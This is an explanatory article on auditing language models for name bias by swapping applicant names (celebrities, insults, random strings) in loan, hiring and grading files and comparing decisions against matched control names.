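# Testing language model decisions with famous, offensive and nonsense names

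## What a name test is and where it came from

A name test checks whether a language model's decision about a person changes when only the person's name changes. Banks, employers and schools can use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to screen loan applications, rank job candidates or grade essays. In most of these tasks the name only identifies the file, so changing it should not change the decision. The test is related to two older methods, field experiments on hiring discrimination and routine software testing.

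Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen applications for a $15,000 loan. One applicant earns $52,000 a year, has held the same job for five years and has never missed a payment. A tester submits this application under the names Daniel Mercer, Taylor Swift, Worthless Idiot and Qzxvk Wplrt, and changes nothing else. If the model reliably approves Mercer and rejects Qzxvk Wplrt, income and payment history cannot explain the difference. The name should not affect the model's judgment of whether this income can support the loan. The bank might reasonably want to check the identity of an applicant called Worthless Idiot, but that is a separate task from scoring the loan.

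A name swap replaces the name in a case and leaves every other word unchanged. A probe name is an unusual name that a tester puts into a case to see whether the decision changes. The loan example has three probe names.

### How a language model reaches a decision

A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to a language model. A prompt for a decision about a person usually contains a task description, the person's file and a request for an answer in a fixed form. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built a realistic prompt from applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They gave the model the job requirements, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They then asked for a prose summary of the applicant's qualifications and several ratings from 1 to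 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

A traditional credit-scoring formula uses entries such as income and debts and ignores the applicant's name. A language model processes the whole prompt, including the name. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common first name is often a single token, while a nonsense name like Qzxvk will probably be split into several. From the sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the name is part of the sequence, it can affect every one of those probabilities, and no step excludes it as irrelevant.

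In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko explains how a name can shift a model's answer. The training text might include online listings in which cars sold by people with Black-sounding names go for less. If a user then asks what to offer for a used car and gives only the seller's name, the model is more likely to suggest a lower price when that name sounds Black. This can happen without any intent, because the model reproduces an association in the data.

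A language model usually picks the next token partly by chance, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, defines temperature as the amount of randomness in the response, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a default of 1. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

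A name test run at temperature 0 can miss a large change in the model's probabilities and exaggerate a small one, depending on whether the change alters which token is likelier. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.60 and "deny" 0.40 for the Mercer file. At temperature 1, the bank would see about six approvals in ten runs. At 0.5, the probability of approval rises to about 0.69, and at 0 the software always picks the likelier token, so every run ends in approval. If the celebrity's name raises the original probability to 0.70, a tester working at temperature 0 sees approval under both names and records no effect. But if the original probability were 0.51 with Mercer's name and 0.49 with the insult, the same tester would see the decision flip every time.

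On many current models, the tester cannot choose the temperature. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the name can affect the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says to remove the temperature setting and the settings that return token probabilities from any request with reasoning switched on. On GPT-6 Astra, reasoning cannot be switched off. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that requests to that model must either set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unspecified. With such models, a tester can neither remove the randomness nor read the 0.60 probability directly, and has to estimate it by sending the same file many times.

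The results of a name test also depend on the form of the answer. Yes-or-no answers are the least sensitive, because a name can greatly change the model's probability of saying yes without changing the answer it gives. Nyarko says that earlier hiring tests with yes-or-no questions gave mixed results, and that open-ended questions showed much clearer gaps. When GPT-4 was asked how much to pay for a used bicycle, it suggested about $150 if the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 if the name sounded Black.

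Scores keep more information than yes-or-no decisions, until a cut-off turns them back into decisions. Gaebler and colleagues applied different cut-offs to the ratings of the original applications, before swapping any names. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The estimates were imprecise, but the group that passed more often changed with the cut-off. In a ranking, applicants also compete for places, so a probe name that moves one applicant down moves up another whose file the tester never edited.

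### Invariance

Invariance is the property that a decision stays the same when something irrelevant to it changes. Write x for the original file, x' for a copy that differs from x only in the name, and f for whatever turns a file into a decision. The decision is invariant to the name swap if

f(x) = f(x')

In the loan example, x is the Mercer file and each of the other three copies is an x'. Because the model samples its output, two single runs can differ by chance alone, so f(x) is best read as the probability of approval or the average score over many runs.

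The equation contains no correct answer, so a tester does not have to know whether Mercer deserves the loan, only that Mercer and Qzxvk Wplrt deserve the same treatment. This saves testers from labeling thousands of files by hand, but it also makes the test easy to pass for bad reasons, such as turning down every applicant.

### The hiring experiments

Social scientists were swapping names in experiments long before language models existed. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious written applications to real decision-makers and vary only a detail that signals the applicant's group. Researchers in Britain were using the method by 1970. In the best-known American example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 made-up résumés.

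For most advertisements they sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. To choose the first names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for names far more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would assume from each name, with thirty people per name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but which many people did not associate with African-Americans.

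Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and résumés with African-American names 6.45 percent. The researchers estimated that this gap of 3.2 percentage points matched the effect of about eight extra years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent under a White name, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent under an African-American name, an increase that could easily be chance.

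Bertrand and Mullainathan list several weaknesses in their experiment. It measured callbacks, not job offers. A name only suggests race, and some employers may not have noticed it or drawn the inference. An employer who saw the same résumé under two names would also become suspicious, so the experiment compares averages across many employers and cannot show what a particular employer would have done with the other name. A tester can submit the same résumé to a language model under both names, in separate sessions that share no memory, as often as the budget allows.

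Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to language models by making eight copies of each of 801 real applications, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and changing the names, pronouns and other signs of identity to match. The eight models they tested generally rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately above White ones. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, found something close to the reverse on race and ethnicity. They asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the hiring decision, without specifying what it was, and counted acceptances. In many of their settings White names did better than Hispanic ones, with gaps of 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups. Both studies used models that are now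 several generations old, but their disagreement is still a reason not to assume that a result from one task or model holds for another.

### Invariance tests for language software

The second source of name tests is software engineering. Programmers often have to test a program without knowing its correct output. One solution, called metamorphic testing, is to check a relation between outputs instead, by changing the input in a way that should make no difference and seeing whether the output changes.

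Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied a similar idea to systems that flag abusive comments. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. They proposed a rule, counterfactual token fairness, under which swapping one identity word for another may move the score only slightly:

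|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the model's score for the comment, x' is any version with the identity words swapped, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. Setting ε to zero gives back the strict equation. The rule must hold for every comment and every permitted swap, so someone has to decide which swaps to permit. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should arguably receive different scores, since only the first is a common insult. They leave such pairs out of the requirement.

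Two years later, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned the approach into a general toolkit called CheckList. One of its three test types is the invariance test, which makes a harmless edit and expects the same prediction. In one such test, they swapped ordinary first names in tweets about airlines, such as Sharon for Erin or Jon for Sean, and ran the tweets through five systems that label text as positive or negative. A system failed if its label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The systems failed between 2.4 and 15.1 percent of the time, and Google's commercial product failed most often. An earlier method for measuring how far names move a model's scores, Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis, had appeared in 2019.

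CheckList also contains early versions of the stranger tests. When the researchers added random web addresses and user handles, such as @pi9QDK, to the same kind of tweet, failure rates ranged from 7.4 to 24.8 percent. In another test, two research models judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Replacing Hillary Clinton with the unknown Nicole Perez in both questions should not have changed the answer, but edits of this kind changed it in roughly one case in ten. The toolkit also tested for the opposite error, ignoring a name that matters. When the name was changed in only one of the two questions, the models should have called the questions different, but about a third of the time they did not.

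The commercial systems that Ribeiro and colleagues tested passed some simple fairness checks, but the researchers concluded only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail those checks.

### How probe names differ from the names in discrimination audits

In a discrimination audit, each name represents a group. An and colleagues used 300 first names, fifty for each combination of two genders and three racial or ethnic groups, and picked the names most representative of each group. Any one name has little effect on the result, because the result is an average over the fifty.

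Testers choose a probe name for its link to a particular person, or its lack of one, rather than to represent a group such as women or musicians. "Taylor Swift" refers to one person about whom the model has absorbed a great deal, while "Qzxvk Wplrt" refers to no one. Wang and Song (2026) make the same distinction in *When the Text Is Silent*, where they use celebrity names to point to specific individuals, unlike earlier audits that used names to signal race or gender. In one part of their study, models read short notes about job applicants, some of whom had the name of one of 995 widely known public figures, and rated their suitability for leadership from 1 to 10.

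Extreme names may make an effect detectable with fewer runs. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points around an approval rate of 50 percent takes about 4,400 independent runs per name, while a gap of 20 points takes about 100. A small test is therefore enough if a dictator's name or an insult moves a decision much further than Emily or Lakisha would. But the result can't be used to estimate discrimination. The name Taylor Swift may have no effect on a model's decisions even if the model rates Emily above Lakisha, and a model that marks down Worthless Idiot may treat all real applicants alike.

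A famous name still carries group signals. Taylor Swift, for example, is recognisably a woman's name, and a model could be reacting to that alone. Wang and Song therefore matched their public figures with unrelated names of the same gender and region, and gave both the same text.

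## Deciding whether the name should matter

When a name swap changes a model's decision, the model has made an error only if the name was irrelevant to that decision. Before running the test, the tester has to decide whether the name is relevant, which depends on the task as well as the name.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) recognized the problem of deciding when a name should matter in their own work, *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment, such as "he" or "her", with the names of controversial public figures. They then measured how much a toxicity model's and a sentiment model's scores changed. They started from the assumption that the scores should not change. That assumption holds for a sentence like "I hate Rihanna", which expresses the same feeling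 whichever singer it mentions. Yet their toxicity model gave that sentence 0.69 out of 1 and "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90.

The assumption that changing a name shouldn't change the score fails for "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that these sentences should get very different sentiment scores, because their meaning depends on the name. A sentiment model that scored them alike would pass an invariance test but get at least one of them badly wrong. They argue that trends across a large and varied set of comments still indicate bias, even if the assumption fails for some comments. That is a fair defence of using an average, but the average still mixes justified changes with unjustified ones. Someone testing a loan or grading decision can avoid this problem because they choose both the file and the task, so they can decide case by case whether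 the name is relevant.

Testers also have to decide which occurrences of a name to change. In a history essay about Stalin, replacing "Stalin" with "Gandhi" throughout would make most of the claims false, so the grade should fall. The grade should stay the same if only the student's name on the cover sheet is replaced. A find-and-replace over the whole file can change both kinds of occurrence, so a name swap should change only those that refer to the person being assessed.

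### When a name is irrelevant, doubtful or evidence

Grading an anonymous essay is the clearest case in which the name must not matter. The school has decided that the grader should not know who wrote the essay, and everything the grade depends on is in the text. The grade should stay the same if "Taylor Swift" or an insult appears at the top of the page, though a teacher may want to find out who typed the insult for disciplinary reasons.

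A loan application from "Vipkp Qixby" is harder to judge. Ji and Rzepka made this name from ten random letters for an experiment on language models in *Fame Bias* (2024). A careful bank clerk who saw it on a form would wonder whether a transfer error had scrambled the field, a colleague had left a test record in the live system, or someone was playing a prank. It could also be a real name, badly transliterated or from an unfamiliar language. The clerk could resolve most of these possibilities by asking the applicant to confirm the name. Lowering the credit score wouldn't help, and it would penalise an applicant whose name is real. The name justifies a query but shouldn't change how the bank assesses the applicant's income and payment history.

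In other tasks the name is evidence. A journal checking for conflicts of interest needs to know whether a proposed reviewer is also an author of the paper, and can start by comparing names. Banks may not lend to people or organisations under sanctions, so they compare their customers' names with official lists. *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), by OpenSanctions, which does this kind of matching, warns that a name may be the only clue available.

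Language models can be good at sanctions screening because they respond to small differences between names. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested models from four families on organisation names and street addresses. The models had to recognise "Havin Bank Ltd" as a match for "Havin Bank Limited" and reject "Haven Banking Co." On average, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best conventional matching software and raised the detection rate by 11 percent. They left out the names of individuals, which raise extra problems of transliteration. The results still show that invariance would be the wrong standard here, since a screener that ignored the name would be useless.

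Even in sanctions screening, a matching name is only a reason to investigate further. In guidance updated in September 2026, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, advises banks to compare the whole list entry with what they know about the customer, including date of birth, identification number and nationality. It notes that many potential matches are false. The guidance also covers famous names, such as when a customer shares the name of a sanctioned government leader but has a passport photo that looks nothing like press photographs of the leader. If the bank can reasonably conclude that the match is wrong, it may go ahead with the transaction.

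### The namesake problem

Almost no one who has a celebrity's name is the celebrity. Ji and Rzepka, citing the genealogy website Geneanet, report that nearly 4,000 people in the United States are named Michael Jordan. If all of them were equally likely to apply for a loan, the chance that an application under that name came from the basketball player would be about 1 in 4,000. If he were ten times as likely to apply as any of the others, the chance would still be about 1 in 400. An applicant who earns $52,000 a year and wants to borrow $15,000 is plainly not him.

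A model that scores this applicant higher because it connects his name with a rich athlete is using a fact about the wrong man. Nothing in the file suggests that the applicant is rich. Wang and Song point out that people often share names, so a model's reaction to famous names also affects ordinary people.

Very few Americans are likely to be named Arnold Schwarzenegger, so an application under that name is more likely to be a joke or a false identity than one under the name Michael Jordan. It is reasonable for the bank to ask who is applying, as with Vipkp Qixby, but it still has no reason to judge the stated income differently.

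People have been refused credit because their names resembled someone else's. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) reports that a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit in 2011, saying that he appeared on a government "terrorist list". His name only resembled one on the list. The credit bureau TransUnion had put an alert on his file and, according to the legal news site JD Supra, had compared only first and last names. The resulting lawsuit covered 8,185 people. A language model that treats a name as proof of identity would make the same mistake.

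Asking someone to verify their name can also do harm if the check is repeated after they have answered. Rogelberg (2025), in *An Indiana lawyer named Mark Zuckerberg is suing Meta*, reports on a bankruptcy lawyer who shares his name with Meta's chief executive. The lawyer alleges in his suit that Meta disabled his pages nine times in eight years for "impersonating a celebrity". Each time, he had to send in images of his driver's license and videos of his face, and he told Rogelberg that getting an account back sometimes took four to six months. Meta said it had disabled the account in error. It was reasonable for Meta to check his identity once, but after that his name should have had no further effect.

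### Writing down the correct output for a loan file

The bank has to answer three questions about Daniel Mercer's loan application: whether the applicant can repay $15,000, whether the bank knows who the applicant is, and whether it may legally lend to them. How much the name should matter depends on the question, so the tester should write down a separate correct answer for each.

| Name on the file | Ability to repay | Identity | Sanctions |
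|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Mercer | The reference score | Routine check | No match |
| Michael Jordan | Same as Mercer | Routine check | No match |
| Vipkp Qixby | Same as Mercer | Ask the applicant to confirm the name | No match |
| Worthless Idiot | Same as Mercer | Ask the applicant to confirm the name | No match |
| Same name as a person on the sanctions list, but a different birth date and nationality | Same as Mercer | Routine check | Flag, compare the other details, then clear |

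The repayment column contains no scores because the test only compares the other rows with Mercer's. The last row is included to detect a model that ignores names completely, which would get the repayment column right but miss the sanctions match.

The table also affects how the tester words the prompt. If the model may answer only "approve" or "deny", one word has to cover all three judgements. When the model denies Vipkp Qixby, the tester cannot tell whether the denial was based on the applicant's risk or on the possibility that the applicant isn't real. The tester can solve this by asking for three separate answers or by allowing a third option such as "refer to staff". Wang and Song included a similar option, "cannot determine", when they asked models to label facts about a person, such as occupation and age. It was the correct label for occupation in one text, which mentioned only that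 someone had joined a community choir and practised every evening.

The tester should fill in the table before seeing any results, because almost any result is easy to excuse afterwards. Otherwise, the tester can call it sensible caution if the model marks down Vipkp Qixby and praise the model for ignoring the name if it doesn't, so the model passes either way and the test measures nothing.

Wang and Song took this precaution further than most testers will need to. They explored the models' behaviour on 300 public figures, then fixed their predictions and method of analysis. Before analysing the other 695 figures, they stored a digital fingerprint of the plan that would reveal any later change. In one model, a famous name raised leadership ratings by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale in the first group but by only 0.15 points in the second, which was too small to pass the statistical test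 they had set. Without the second group, they would have reported an effect more than twice as large.

### Would a sensible person ignore an absurd name?

There is a good argument that the repayment column is wrong for Vipkp Qixby and Worthless Idiot. Somebody who invents a name may also have invented the income and the payment history, so an experienced loan officer would trust every line of the application a little less. On this view, a model would be right to infer a lower score from the application, and ignoring the name would be naive.

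The argument can be put in numbers. Let q be the probability that the application is genuine. Suppose that a genuine applicant with this file repays 95 percent of the time and a fake one 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of repayment is then

P(repay) = q × 0.95 + (1 − q) × 0.10

For Daniel Mercer, the probability q that the applicant is real might be 0.99, which gives a 94 percent chance of repayment. If the name Vipkp Qixby lowers q to 0.5, the chance falls to about 53 percent. These inputs are invented, but any lender who thinks fake applicants repay less often should lower the estimate somewhat when a name looks fake.

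The same reasoning barely supports a higher score for a celebrity's name. Even if the basketball player were certain to repay, a 1 in 4,000 chance that he is the applicant would raise the estimate by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The reasoning doesn't support a higher score for the essay either, because a made-up name on the cover sheet doesn't change the quality of the writing.

For the loan, the argument holds as long as nobody has checked the file. But a sensible loan officer would check it before refusing the loan. A phone call or a look at a passport would move q close to 1 or 0, whereas lowering the score penalizes the applicant without resolving the doubt. An applicant who really has a strange name may never find out why the bank refused the loan.

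The tester can remove the doubt behind this objection, for example by adding the same sentence to every copy of the file, including Mercer's. The sentence would state that the bank has confirmed the applicant's identity, income and payment history from official documents. The name then gives no legitimate reason to change the repayment score, so "same as Mercer" is the right answer for every row.

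The test is worth running both with and without that sentence. If Vipkp Qixby scores lower only when the sentence is missing, the model was probably reacting to doubts about the application, much as the loan officer would. If the gap remains when the sentence is included, those doubts do little to justify it.

The added sentence is less convincing when the name is more absurd. A reader might reasonably doubt that any bank has seen a passport in the name of Worthless Idiot, and a model might discount the sentence for the same reason. Thousands of people could produce a passport in the name of Michael Jordan, so a gap that remains for that name after the sentence is added is stronger evidence of an error than an equally large gap for the insult.

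## Choosing the probe names and their controls

If replacing Daniel Mercer's name with Taylor Swift's on his loan file changes the score, the cause could be what the model learned about the singer, her good reputation, the gender the name suggests, or the model treating the application as a joke. To find out which, a tester compares the probe name with matched controls, which are ordinary names that resemble it in every respect except the one being tested. A famous name usually needs several controls because no single one can separate all these explanations.

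### What each kind of name changes

The table shows how six kinds of probe name differ from an ordinary name like Daniel Mercer. Charles Manson led the American cult that committed a series of murders in 1969. Windfield is a real but very rare American first name, and Nalvo Pirte is made up.

| Kind of name | Remembered facts | Associations | Gender and ethnic signals | Plausibility | Length | Tokens |
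|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admired public figure (Taylor Swift) | Many | Good | Clear | Depends on how many people share the name | Ordinary | Few |
| Notorious public figure (Charles Manson) | Many | Bad | Clear | Depends on how many people share the name | Ordinary | Few |
| Offensive name (Worthless Idiot) | None | Bad, from the words themselves | Weak or none | Very low | Varies | Few |
| Random string (Qzxvk Wplrt) | None | Few | Weak or none | Very low | Tester's choice | Many |
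| Invented, pronounceable name (Nalvo Pirte) | None | Slight, from the sound | Vague | Moderate | Tester's choice | Several |
| Rare real name (Windfield Mercer) | Few or none | Slight | Often clear | High, though the model may doubt it | Ordinary | Several |

Comparing an admired name with a notorious one isolates the effect of good and bad associations only if the two people are about equally famous and their names give similar signals about gender and ethnicity. Taylor Swift and Joseph Stalin are a poor pair because they differ in gender and ethnicity as well as reputation.

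Fame is easy to overlook when choosing controls. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by the number of Google results for a name. When the researchers asked models to name the author of a text, every model did better with more famous authors. In the initial collection, White men typically had more than three times as many search results as Black women. Without a correction, comparing those groups would partly have measured fame.

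Insults and random strings are both implausible as names, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the insult. "Worthless" and "Idiot" are ordinary English words that a model splits into a few tokens, while "Qzxvk" has no meaning and splits into many. A better control is a harmless phrase that is also not a name, such as "Overnight Guest", which has the same number of letters in each word as "Worthless Idiot".

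A model may not recognise a rare real name as a person's name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or medical syndrome. They put the names into two-sentence texts that would make sense about either a person or a thing, and asked twelve models to pick out the personal information. The models caught a 20 to 40 percent smaller share of these names than of common American first names. Popular models took the surname Adomite for a substance, perhaps because adamite is a mineral. The texts were deliberately ambiguous, and a loan form with an "applicant" field leaves less room for confusion, but rare names that don't look like places or products are still safer.

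### How names split into tokens

A tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers build theirs with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, joins them, and adds the result to the vocabulary as a new piece. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

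A name that is common in the sample, such as Emily, eventually becomes a single piece. A rarer name stays in several pieces because the process ends before all its letters are joined. Qzxvk stays in even smaller pieces because its pairs of letters are also unusual.

How a name splits into tokens also depends on the model. Nancy is one token in BERT, an early language model, but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy" (An and Rudinger, 2023, *Nichelle and Nancy*).

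Very few names are single tokens. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter records, through the tokenizers of twelve models. Of these, 23,095 names, fewer than 5 percent, were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all twelve. These counts include names that are a single token only in an unusual form, such as all capitals. GPT-5's tokenizer had 13,575 single-token names by this measure, but only 6,769 in the usual form, capitalised and following a space.

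In a sample of 7,469 fairly common names, 65 percent of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12 percent of Black women's names. Common and short names are more likely to be single tokens, but after Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 3.4 times as high for men's names as for women's, and less than half as high for Black names as for White ones. A tester who uses only single-token names as controls will end up with too many White men's names.

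### Whether the number of tokens matters

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects how models assess people. They formed 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one that split into two or three tokens. Both names in a pair came from the same racial and gender group and were similar in frequency and length. They used half of the pairs to set up the measurement and the other half to test it.

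Three small models read the same file under both names, followed by the words "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers then looked partway through the model's computation, at the probabilities of a short list of adjectives, and combined them into a score:

S = Σ P(a) × w(a)

Here P(a) is the probability of adjective a, and w(a) is its weight. In the lending task "reliable" had a weight of 2.50 and "suspicious" −2.81, so a higher score means a more favourable view of the applicant.

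In lending, single-token names scored 0.051 higher on average, but nearly all of that came from Qwen3-4B, where the gap was 0.154. It was 0.002 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.003 in Ministral-3B. Just before the models produced a word, the average gap had grown to 0.081 in lending, but in hiring it had reversed, from 0.072 in favour of single-token names to 0.100 against them.

In a wider set of eight small models, the final lending gap clearly favoured single-token names in two models and names split into several tokens in two others. In the remaining four, the gap could have been due to chance. Token count may therefore matter, but nobody can predict which way, so it is best to compare names with the same number of tokens.

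The experiment can't show that splitting a name into several tokens itself causes these gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei matched names on how common they are among people, but they couldn't observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, and single-token names may have appeared more often.

Earlier work had linked rare names to less consistent answers. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) put the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent American first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as what somebody would want to do after a doctor told them to rest. The models were GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, all tiny by current standards.

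After training on the task, the models were about as accurate with rare names as with common ones. But their answers varied slightly more from one rare name to the next, with agreement about 1 to 2 percent lower than among common names. Rarity wasn't the only difference, because the rare names examined also split into more tokens and included Leuven and Navajo, which are better known as a city and a people.

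An and Rudinger tried to separate the effect of token count from the effects of race and gender. They compared names from the same demographic group with different numbers of tokens, then names from different groups with the same number. In BERT, both token count and demographic group affected the answers. The results for two other early models were similar but weaker.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found no clear effect of token count when small models chose which of two first names better fitted a sentence. All the names tested were among the 500 most popular for their decade and gender. Few of those are likely to split into many tokens, so the result is weak evidence about a name like Qzxvk.

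### Four controls for a famous name

Wang and Song gave each public figure up to four control names, 3,906 in all. For Taylor Swift, the four could be:

- **Same first name:** Taylor Whitcomb, with a surname of similar origin.
- **Same surname:** Kelsey Swift, with a first name of similar origin.
- **Near-miss name:** Tayler Swift, one letter away from the original.
- **Synthetic name:** Kelsey Whitcomb, an unrelated but plausible name that suggests the same gender and region.

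If Taylor Whitcomb scores as high as Taylor Swift, the increase comes from the first name rather than the singer. The near-miss name, Tayler Swift, tests whether the model needs the exact spelling. If it gets the same treatment as the singer's name, the model may be reading it as a typing error. Wang and Song did not match the names on token count, so a tester who wants to rule out token count as a cause has to check it separately.

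The example reuses the same two first names and two surnames, which allows a further calculation. Write s for the average score a name receives over many runs. The effect of the full name, beyond the effects of its two parts, is

s(Taylor Swift) − s(Taylor Whitcomb) − s(Kelsey Swift) + s(Kelsey Whitcomb)

Suppose the four scores are 74, 71, 70 and 70. Taylor Swift scores 4 points more than Kelsey Whitcomb. The first name alone adds 1 point, the surname alone adds none, and the remaining 3 appear only when the two are together. The surname control is worth including because, as *Name of Thrones* (2025) notes, researchers have paid much less attention to surnames than to first names.

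This calculation can underestimate the effect of fame, because some first names alone bring a famous person to mind. *You are grounded!* (2020) tested how well a first name could be predicted from what older models wrote after the name and the words "is a". For the largest version of GPT-2, Hillary was the most predictable name, with a score of 0.95 out of 1, followed closely by Donald and Bernie. Hillary Whitcomb would therefore be a poor control for Hillary Clinton. If the politician's name raised or lowered the score, the control's score would probably move slightly in the same direction, and the subtraction would remove part of the effect.

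### Checking which names the model knows

Wang and Song used Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to remove any control name that belonged to a notable person. They counted a person as notable if the entry had links to at least ten Wikipedia editions or related sites. They then asked each model about every name on its own, to find out whether it knew of a specific real person with exactly that name. They instructed the model not to guess and, if the name closely resembled that of someone it knew, to give that person's name. The table shows the results in percent.

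| Model | Public figures recognised | Near misses linked to the figure | Same first name: claimed as known | Same surname: claimed as known | Synthetic names claimed as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7 | 66.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8 | 95.3 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5 | 79.2 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 14.5 |

The models recognised almost all the celebrities, so a tester can expect a well-known name to work as a probe. They also linked most near-miss names to the right person, which makes such names poor stand-ins for unknown people. The models may make this link less often in practice, because the prompt asked about resemblances and a loan prompt would not.

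Surprisingly, Gemini claimed to know a real person behind one in five synthetic names (last column). It made this claim slightly less often for names that shared a first name or surname with a celebrity, so the shared names probably didn't cause the claims.

Wang and Song treat these claims as false familiarity, and many of them probably are. Some could be correct, since a footballer with Wikipedia articles in three languages would have passed their screen. The difference matters little to a tester, because Kelsey Whitcomb is no longer an unknown applicant if the model treats her name as familiar, rightly or wrongly.

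Supposedly neutral names need the same recognition check as famous ones, on the model under test. If a model labels 20 percent of synthetic names as known, independently for each name, the chance that it labels at least one of three controls as known is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The tester should ask about each name several times, in sessions separate from the loan decision, and replace any control that the model labels as known.

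A model can still prefer some names that pass this check over others. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models to choose between pairs of common American first names, using fifty different wordings. Four of the models chose names that began with a vowel over names that didn't about three-quarters of the time. All five preferred names that were more popular for babies born in 2020. These preferences may be too weak to change a loan score, since a forced choice can reveal even slight ones, but they are still a good reason to use several ordinary names and average their results.

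Asking a language model to generate the controls is risky because models tend to reuse a few names. When *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) banned such names for story characters, the models switched to invented ones, and the share of German characters with first names found in a Berlin birth register fell from 42.7 to 8.7 percent. Combining first names and surnames from public records and then running the recognition check is safer.

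### A panel for the loan file

The following thirteen names would suit a test of the repayment score. The rest of the file stays the same, including the sentence confirming that the bank has checked the applicant's details.

| Name | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Mercer | None | Reference name |
| Kelsey Whitcomb | Daniel Mercer | Gender, plus the ordinary difference between two names |
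| Taylor Whitcomb | Kelsey Whitcomb | The first name Taylor |
| Kelsey Swift | Kelsey Whitcomb | The surname Swift |
| Taylor Swift | The three names above, using the formula | The famous person |
| Tayler Swift | Taylor Swift | Exact spelling |
| Fred Rogers | Daniel Mercer | Fame with good associations |
| Charles Manson | Fred Rogers | Bad associations in place of good ones |
| Windfield Mercer | Daniel Mercer | Rarity of the first name |
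| Nalvo Pirte | Windfield Mercer | Being invented, plus the change of surname |
| Qzxvk Wplrt | Nalvo Pirte | Being unpronounceable |
| Overnight Guest | Daniel Mercer | Not being a name |
| Worthless Idiot | Overnight Guest | The insult |

Fred Rogers, the American children's television host, is a better match for Charles Manson than Taylor Swift. Both were famous American men, and both names could easily belong to an ordinary applicant. The comparison still can't separate the effect of a bad reputation from the effect of the facts behind it. Manson spent decades in prison, and a model that confused the applicant with him might rate the application lower because a prisoner has little income.

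The tester needs to check token counts before the test starts. Windfield probably splits into more tokens than Daniel, so a difference between their results could come from rarity or token count. By trying several rare names, the tester may find one with the same count as Daniel and can then run both versions. The tester can also shorten a random string until it has as many tokens as Nalvo Pirte, although the two will then differ in length in characters. If a company doesn't publish its tokenizer, the tester can send two requests that differ only in the name and compare the input token counts the service reports.

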